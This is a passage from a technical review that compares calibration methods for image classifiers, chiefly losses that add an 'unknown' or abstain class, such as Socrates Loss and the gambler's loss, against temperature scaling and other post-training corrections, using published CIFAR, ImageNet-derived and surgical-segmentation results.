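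Self-adaptive training came closest to an independent calibration test when Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues used it as a baseline for Socrates Loss. The results were mixed, and they are hard to interpret because the team apparently counted "unknown" as a wrong answer.

### A rounding error that handicaps the baseline

Comparisons on newer networks should use 64-bit numbers to compute confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers using the usual 32-bit numbers often round very high class probabilities to exactly 1, which ties images with different confidences. For a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking a right prediction above a wrong one was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers and 85.9% with 32-bit numbers.

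Rounding in a test that used 32-bit numbers could therefore make an unknown class look better than ordinary confidence on a transformer. Rounding can't explain the original results for the gambler's loss, because those came from convolutional networks, where the same drop in precision changed the ranking by less than 0.1 points on all six datasets. Jaeger and colleagues did not train any transformers with the gambler's loss.

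### Shifted images and outliers

The methods in this section did not train on outliers, but their unknown output might still rise on unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues had seen this with a small network and artificial points, and Jaeger and colleagues later tested it on photographs. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the table gives the chance, in percent, that a correctly classified test image ranked above an outlier.

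| Score | CIFAR-10 images | House numbers | Tiny-ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, largest class probability | 86.4 | 88.4 | 84.3 |
| Gambler's loss, unknown output | 84.4 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary, largest logit | 86.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |

The unknown output beat ordinary confidence on house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet images but did worse on CIFAR-10 images, which look most like the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier for an unknown class with its own training images. But the largest logit of an ordinary network did better than the unknown output on two of the three collections, and it requires neither an extra class nor a new loss.

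Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) extended this kind of test to 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained VGG-13 networks with three methods, including the gambler's loss, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups. They also fine-tuned Vision Transformers, but not with the gambler's loss. They took outliers from six collections of scenes, textures and house numbers, which they sorted into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in another model's feature space.

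The other researchers measured ranking, not calibration. Their main analysis compares scores within each training method to find the best ones, so it doesn't show whether the gambler's loss made a network better at detecting outliers.

It does show that the training method had little effect on which scores worked best. With all three methods, scores based on class probabilities and learned confidence outputs were best at detecting wrong predictions on familiar images. The energy and the largest logit were best at detecting near outliers. For far outliers, the best scores mostly compared the direction of an image's features with the directions of the classes. The unknown output was not among the scores that most consistently did best on outliers.

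With the gambler's networks, the leading group for far outliers included two more scores, both of which measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. The leading groups also changed more than with the other two training methods when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier switched from the average over all thresholds to the error at a single threshold.

The payoffs that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose follow the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. On the dataset with 20 classes, the best payoff was 3 for the unknown output and 20 for the largest class probability, the largest logit and the energy. A payoff of 20 again leaves nothing to gain from abstaining. Their study is not fully independent of the one by Jaeger and colleagues, whose test procedure they followed, but finding the pattern on a new dataset makes coincidence less likely.

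### Noisy labels in surgical images

The abstaining classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues was designed for a different purpose, to learn accurately from unreliable labels. In *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026) tested it on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so an unknown class lets it abstain on individual pixels. They measured accuracy, but not calibration or the ranking of errors.

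They used 4,670 frames from cataract operations (CaDIS) and 1,430 frames from keyhole abdominal surgery (DSAD). To imitate careless annotation, they shrank or enlarged the labelled regions and replaced some labels with wrong ones. They tested five noise levels, from 5% to 25% on CaDIS and from 3% to 15% on DSAD.

Besides the original loss, they tested the Informed Deep Abstaining Classifier, which Schneider and colleagues introduced in 2025 for medical image classification. It assumes that the user has an estimate η of the share of wrong labels, and replaces the original penalty for abstaining:

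loss = (1 − u) · (−log r) + α · (η − a)²

Here, a is the share of the current batch on which the network abstains. The original penalty pushes abstention towards zero, whereas this one pushes it towards the expected noise rate. With η = 0.25, the network can abstain completely on a quarter of the batch and not at all on the rest without a penalty.

Moustafa and colleagues then proposed a general version that works with other losses:

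loss = (1 − u) · L + α · |log((1 − η) / (1 − u))|

L is the loss chosen for the real classes. The researchers combined abstention with two versions of cross-entropy designed for noisy labels, and with the Dice loss, which compares whole regions instead of single pixels. With the Dice loss, the network abstains on classes rather than pixels.

The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent, with clean labels and at the highest noise level. For each class, overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

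| Loss | CaDIS, clean | CaDIS, 25% noise | DSAD, clean | DSAD, 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.0 | 52.3 | 34.3 | 14.4 |
| Original abstaining classifier | 75.3 | 60.6 | 34.0 | 17.7 |
| Informed abstaining classifier | 75.4 | 58.2 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 73.5 | 55.7 | 35.1 | 14.1 |
| The same with abstention | 73.8 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 20.0 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 75.4 | 55.1 | 32.8 | 15.3 |
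| The same with abstention | 75.8 | 61.3 | 33.9 | 15.9 |
| Dice loss | 76.5 | 61.0 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
| The same with abstention | 77.0 | 66.4 | 30.1 | 18.1 |

At the highest noise level, every abstaining loss beat its counterpart without abstention. The original abstaining classifier scored 8.4 points higher than cross-entropy on CaDIS. With clean labels, abstention helped little or not at all. The three new losses beat their counterparts in 28 of 36 comparisons, and all eight exceptions were at the lower noise levels. Moustafa and colleagues tuned every loss for the highest noise level, so the results there probably show abstention at its best.

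Knowing the noise rate did not help. The original classifier had a higher average overlap than the informed one in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and noise level, although many of the differences were small. Schneider, who led the work on the informed version, also co-wrote the new study, so bias against it is unlikely. The researchers knew η because they had added the noise themselves, but in practice it would have to be estimated.

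#### Does the network abstain on the right pixels?

Moustafa and colleagues tracked how often three of the networks abstained on CaDIS with 15% noise. The original classifier soon almost stopped abstaining. The informed classifier continued, but its rate fluctuated. Generalised cross-entropy with abstention settled at about 15%, which they present as the desired behaviour because the network can keep ignoring labels that appear unreliable.

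A steady rate of 15% doesn't show that the network abstains on the 15% of pixels with wrong labels. If L stayed fixed for a pixel, the new loss would be lowest at

u = max(η, 1 − α/L)

This is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula. The rule is the same as for the original abstaining classifier, except that u cannot fall below η. Even a pixel that the network classifies perfectly has a u of 0.15.

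For generalised cross-entropy with the settings used on CaDIS, L can't exceed 2, while α rises to 3 by the end of training. From about epoch 43 of 50, 1 − α/L is therefore below 0.15 for every pixel, and the best u is exactly 0.15 whether a pixel's label is right or wrong. The factor 1 − u then shrinks the loss equally on all pixels, so any selection that protects the network from bad labels has to happen earlier in training.

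At this noise level, generalised cross-entropy had an overlap of 64.8% without abstention and 64.4% with it, so abstaining at a steady rate brought no gain. The original classifier, which had almost stopped abstaining, scored 65.9%, compared with 64.2% for plain cross-entropy. These differences are within the variation between runs, but they suggest that abstaining early in training may be enough. Results in *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* had also suggested that the timing of abstention matters.

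### Methods without an independent test

As of December 2026, no other researchers appear to have replicated the results of Socrates Loss or Energy-Based Open-World Softmax. Socrates Loss dates from this year, so other groups have had little time to test it. Wang and colleagues published Energy-Based Open-World Softmax in 2021, but only their own experiments show its low ECE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. These are the two methods in which the unknown class was meant to improve calibration directly, so the central claim, that adding this class improves calibration, is also the least tested.

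There also seem to be no independent calibration tests at the scale of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. BREEDS comes closest, with about 157,000 training photographs from ImageNet, but it has only 13 classes. Miao and colleagues used an unknown class on an unbalanced version of ImageNet, but they trained that class on real outliers and measured accuracy and outlier detection.

Scale could matter a great deal for the gambler's loss, because the incentive to abstain on every image early in training grows with the number of classes. With a payoff of 20, abstaining on every image cuts an untrained network's average loss from about 4.6 to 3.0 with 100 classes, and from about 6.9 to 3.0 with 1,000.

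## What does an unknown class cost compared with correcting confidence after training?

In experiments by Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, Socrates Loss calibrates networks about as well as ordinary cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, and temperature scaling takes almost no extra compute. The table compares the two methods on test images. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

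| Setting | Socrates Loss | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.42 / 4.39 | 88.52 / 4.67 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.25 / 2.49 | 97.20 / 1.57 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 77.72 / 0.81 | 78.38 / 2.26 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.26 / 3.45 | 72.10 / 3.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.39 / 2.86 | 77.59 / 2.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT from scratch | 49.07 / 4.10 | 48.41 / 1.83 |
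| CIFAR-100, pretrained ViT | 91.83 / 5.30 | 74.50 / 7.60 |

Excluding the pretrained ViT, Socrates Loss and temperature scaling each have the lower ECE in three of the six settings. Their average ECEs are 3.0% and 2.7%, respectively. Socrates Loss leads most clearly on Food-101, and temperature scaling leads most clearly with the ViT trained from scratch. With the ResNet-110, there is no real difference. On CIFAR-10, Socrates Loss has a slightly lower ECE, but its ECE is higher when the bins hold equal numbers of predictions (6.03% against 5.31%).

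Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that Socrates Loss still performs best when they include networks corrected after training. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the VGG-16 results on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling gives both higher accuracy and lower ECE. Socrates Loss has a lower classwise ECE in all seven settings, but by at most 0.08 points except with the pretrained ViT.

The results for the pretrained ViT are inconclusive because its cross-entropy runs were unreliable, averaging 71% accuracy before correction. A fair comparison would need runs that trained properly.

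### Why did temperature scaling make Socrates networks worse?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the Socrates networks, and it raised ECE every time. They tried two other corrections that are more flexible. *Vector scaling* multiplies each logit by its own factor and adds its own offset. *Matrix scaling* replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits, plus an offset. The table gives ECE in percent.

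| Setting | Socrates | + temperature | + vector | Cross-entropy | + temperature | + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.39 | 8.32 | 3.21 | 9.09 | 4.67 | 2.63 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 0.76 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 0.81 | 7.34 | 1.72 | 7.28 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.45 | 9.41 | 2.67 | 13.17 | 3.03 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 2.86 | 7.19 | 4.44 | 10.17 | 2.90 | 4.82 |
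| CIFAR-100, ViT from scratch | 4.10 | 10.12 | 2.43 | 16.42 | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ViT | 5.30 | 11.66 | 1.77 | 1.49 | 7.60 | 1.96 |

Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence. This counts against their explanation, which is that the method exists to correct overconfidence while most Socrates networks are underconfident. In *Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a slightly underconfident Vision Transformer on ImageNet from 5.60% to 3.77%. Even a program that allowed only temperatures of 1 or more could have used exactly 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The explanation also doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 result, where the Socrates network was overconfident and its ECE still nearly doubled.

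A well-fitted temperature can raise ECE a little, because the fit minimises cross-entropy, not ECE. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) reports that temperature scaling raised ECE from 1.39% to 2.52% for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing, which softens the training labels. With Socrates Loss, temperature scaling raises ECE much more, by between 3.9 and 6.5 points.

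The extra logit is another possible cause. Suppose a network gives 0.70 to cat, 0.25 to dog and 0.05 to "unknown". Dividing all three logits by a temperature of 2 changes the outputs to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, nearly tripling the unknown class's share. If the program drops the extra logit first, the same temperature gives 0.63 for cat and 0.37 for dog. A temperature that suits one procedure may not suit the other, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues don't say which they used. The extra logit can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained ViT trained with cross-entropy has no unknown output and its ECE still rose from 1.49% to 7.60%.

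A poorly fitted temperature seems more likely. The paper gives no details of how the program searched for the temperature. If the search started above 1 and stopped too soon, very overconfident networks would improve and the others would become underconfident. At a temperature of 1.5, for example, a two-class confidence of 0.9 drops to 0.81. The results largely match this pattern, since every network that started with an ECE above 7% improved, and every network that started below 6% got worse, except for one that stayed the same. The Socrates network for CIFAR-10 matches less well, because a moderate temperature above 1 should have helped it. Its fast-moving targets may have left it with large unknown outputs, which would make the treatment of the extra logit matter more.

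The good results with vector scaling also suggest a fitting problem. Vector scaling can do everything temperature scaling can, by using the same multiplier for every class and no offsets. It lowered the ECE of the Socrates networks in five of the seven settings, so their confidence could be corrected after training. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this improvement to its separate adjustment for each class. If the correction included the extra logit, vector scaling could also have lowered that logit's offset. Lowering the offset always reduces cross-entropy, because no held-out image has the label "unknown", and it returns probability to the real classes.

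With 100 classes, matrix scaling fits 10,100 parameters, which is too many for a typical CIFAR-100 validation set of 5,000 images. Vector scaling fits only 200. In the four settings with about 100 classes and no pretraining, networks trained with either loss had an ECE between 31% and 56% after matrix scaling. With ten classes, matrix scaling fits only 110 parameters, and it reduced the ECE of the Socrates network for SVHN to 0.56%.

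If the temperatures were badly fitted, the cross-entropy results in the first table are also worse than they should be. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling left an ECE of 4.67%. Horowitz and Gal reached 0.64% on that dataset by numerically minimising cross-entropy on held-out images, although their ResNet-50 was also a better classifier. Socrates Loss compares best with cross-entropy after vector scaling, when its networks have a lower ECE in five of seven settings, but both methods then depend on a correction after training.

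#### A missing run

Temperature scaling cannot change a network's predictions, yet accuracy differs before and after it. For the pretrained ViT with cross-entropy, accuracy rises from 70.98% to 74.50%.

The corrected results probably leave out one of the five runs. Removing a single run with 56.9% accuracy would raise the average from 70.98% to 74.50% and the standard deviation from 19.18 to 20.20, exactly as published. For the ViT trained from scratch, removing a run with 51.4% accuracy also reproduces both published changes. The missing run has little effect on the comparison of ECE, because ECE varied much less between runs than it increased after temperature scaling.

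### Tuning, storage and the "unknown" answer

Temperature scaling needs one ordinary training run and a search for one number. To tune Socrates Loss, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tried four values of γ, four of α and two batch sizes, or 32 combinations. They used five random seeds for each combination, or three on Food-101. With five seeds, tuning took 160 full training runs for one dataset and network, if every run lasted all 300 epochs.

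In their 2025 study of stochastic masking, Ni and colleagues took 6.4 hours on one GPU to train a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 for 350 epochs. At that speed, 160 runs of 300 epochs would take about 36 days.

The unknown class accounts for only part of this tuning. Batch size can be tuned for any method, and focal loss also needs a value for γ. The unknown class adds one setting, α, and trying four values of it quadruples the search. Fixing α at 0.999 would avoid that, but the target then changes very slowly, and the unknown term gave almost no benefit in the VGG-16 ablation at that value.

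Socrates Loss needs little extra storage. It keeps one target for each training image, which takes about 0.2 megabytes for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 and 5 megabytes for the 1.28 million of ImageNet. The output for the unknown class adds one weight per feature to the last layer. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues do not report training times, but the formula should not slow training much, unlike the sampling in Energy-Based Open-World Softmax.

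The stored targets complicate the training program, which has to identify each image whenever it comes up again. If several machines share the work, they all need the same up-to-date targets. The method also relies on many passes over the data. In a single pass with α = 0.999, no target can fall below 0.999, so the unknown term would have almost no effect.

Users of the network must then decide what to do when "unknown" is the top answer. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues don't propose a rule for this.

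One option is to give no answer when "unknown" has the highest probability. This gives the user no direct control over coverage, and it can lead to odd decisions. The earlier picture had probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.40 for "unknown". Another picture might have 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The network gives no answer for the first and labels the second "cat", although cat leads dog by 0.10 in the first and only 0.01 in the second.

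The alternative is to take the most probable real class. The user then has to choose between its raw and renormalised probability, and check that the chosen one is calibrated. The published ECEs can't be used for this check, because they were apparently computed with "unknown" counted as a wrong answer.

Temperature scaling avoids all these decisions. It also can't make a network abstain on everything, as some losses with an unknown class can.

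### Held-out labels

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues object that correcting confidence after training needs labelled images that the network hasn't trained on, which is a problem when data is scarce. The usual split for CIFAR-100 holds back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images.

But Socrates Loss used held-out labels too, since γ and α were chosen by comparing error rates and ECE on validation images. Horowitz and Gal used the same validation images to choose each method's settings and to fit its temperature, so fitting the temperature needed no extra data. Anyone who has tuned Socrates Loss on validation images can also use them to fit a temperature.

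The objection would be stronger if the same γ and α worked everywhere for Socrates Loss, but across the seven settings the chosen γ ranged from 1 to 4 and the chosen α from 0.8 to 1. After tuning, a user could add the validation images to the training set for a final run, but the best γ might then change. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss needed a larger γ when there was less training data.

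Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also point out that people often download a pretrained model without having any data for correcting its confidence. The publisher could help them by training a calibrated model. Alternatively, the publisher could fit a temperature before release and divide the last layer's weights and offsets by it, which builds the correction into the model.

Temperature scaling is also less reliable when the test images differ from the images used to fit it, as Ni and colleagues mention. A training method that is more robust to such changes would be preferable for that reason, but Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues leave the robustness of Socrates Loss an open question, so it can't yet count as an advantage.

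### Does calibration survive transfer learning?

In transfer learning, a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. Fine-tuning on new classes usually begins by replacing the last layer, which discards any correction to the old outputs. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues argue that calibration must therefore be in the weights carried over to the new task.

Replacing the last layer for a new task removes the unknown output along with the old classes. Only the features could carry over some benefit, but calibration describes how confidence relates to accuracy on a particular task, and the new task has different classes and a new last layer.

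Their experiment doesn't test this idea. They took a standard ViT pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a new last layer and fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-100. They used Socrates Loss only during fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that the effect of starting from a calibrated model is unexplored.

The fine-tuned Socrates network also still needed correction after training. It was underconfident, with an ECE of 5.30%. Vector scaling lowered this to 1.77%, while accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.5%.

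### Recent methods without an unknown class

Other recent methods improve calibration with only the K original outputs. MaC-Cal, from Ni and colleagues, trains a network as usual, freezes its features, and then trains a new classifier on them for 40 epochs while randomly switching off some of the classifier's weights. The share of active weights depends on the gap between confidence and a scaled-down accuracy, both measured on the training images, so this step needs no held-out labels. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-110, MaC-Cal increased training time by about 5%.

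NeSCal, from Horowitz and Gal, links each training image to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space and adds a penalty to cross-entropy when linked images get different class probabilities. The method lengthened training on the CIFAR datasets by less than 1%, but tuning it required about as large a search as tuning Socrates Loss.

Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) also train in two stages with RefCal, the method in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. RefCal first learns features that place images of the same class close together, then trains the classifier with an existing calibration method. They argue that many calibration methods bring the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together.

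In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) use the link between calibration and selective classification to give training images different weights, which requires no extra output. Selective classification is also the field that supplied the unknown class for Socrates Loss. Atarashi and colleagues' method is applied after training and learns limits on the class probabilities from held-out images.

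The next table shows CIFAR-100 results from studies that used the same networks. All figures are ECE in percent, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Network | Study | Cross-entropy | + temperature | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues | 10.17 | 2.90 | Socrates Loss, 2.86 |
| ResNet-110 | Ni and colleagues | 17.85 | – | MaC-Cal, 1.44 |
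| ResNet-110 | Guo and colleagues | 16.5 | 1.3 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Ni and colleagues | 14.36 | – | MaC-Cal, 2.90 |
| ResNet-50 | Horowitz and Gal | 5.90 | 1.61 | NeSCal, 3.95 |
| ResNet-50 | Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | 5.95 | 8.00 | RefCal with cross-entropy, 5.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | Ni and colleagues | 16.04 | – | MaC-Cal, 1.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | Atarashi and colleagues | 7.84 | 1.51 | Dual probability bounding, 1.18 |

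On ResNet-110, MaC-Cal has half the ECE of Socrates Loss, but the two studies trained their networks differently. Their cross-entropy baselines differ by more than seven points, and Ni and colleagues used a single random seed. Relative to their own baselines, MaC-Cal reduced ECE by 92% and Socrates Loss reduced it by 72%. Temperature scaling had already reduced ECE by 92% in 2017.

The ResNet-50 comparison depends heavily on how well the correction after training works. Horowitz and Gal started from almost the same cross-entropy ECE as Hebbalaguppe and colleagues. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered it to 1.61% in Horowitz and Gal's study but raised it to 8.00% in the other. RefCal's ECE of 5.20% is therefore better than temperature scaling in its own study, but more than three times Horowitz and Gal's temperature-scaled result.

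Horowitz and Gal made the most useful comparison, because they applied temperature scaling to every training method. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap in ECE between the best and worst method was 2.2 to 6.3 points before temperature scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points after. Temperature scaling alone could therefore provide most of the ECE improvement that the training methods had achieved.

A training method can still be worth using if it improves something that temperature scaling can't. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, NeSCal raised accuracy from 75.3% to 77.2%. After temperature scaling, its ECE was the same as with plain cross-entropy training, but its average cross-entropy on test images was 6% lower. It also ranked right predictions above wrong ones better than ordinary training did in all five image settings. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report neither test cross-entropy nor ranking for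 Socrates Loss, and its accuracy was slightly lower than ordinary training's in four of seven settings.
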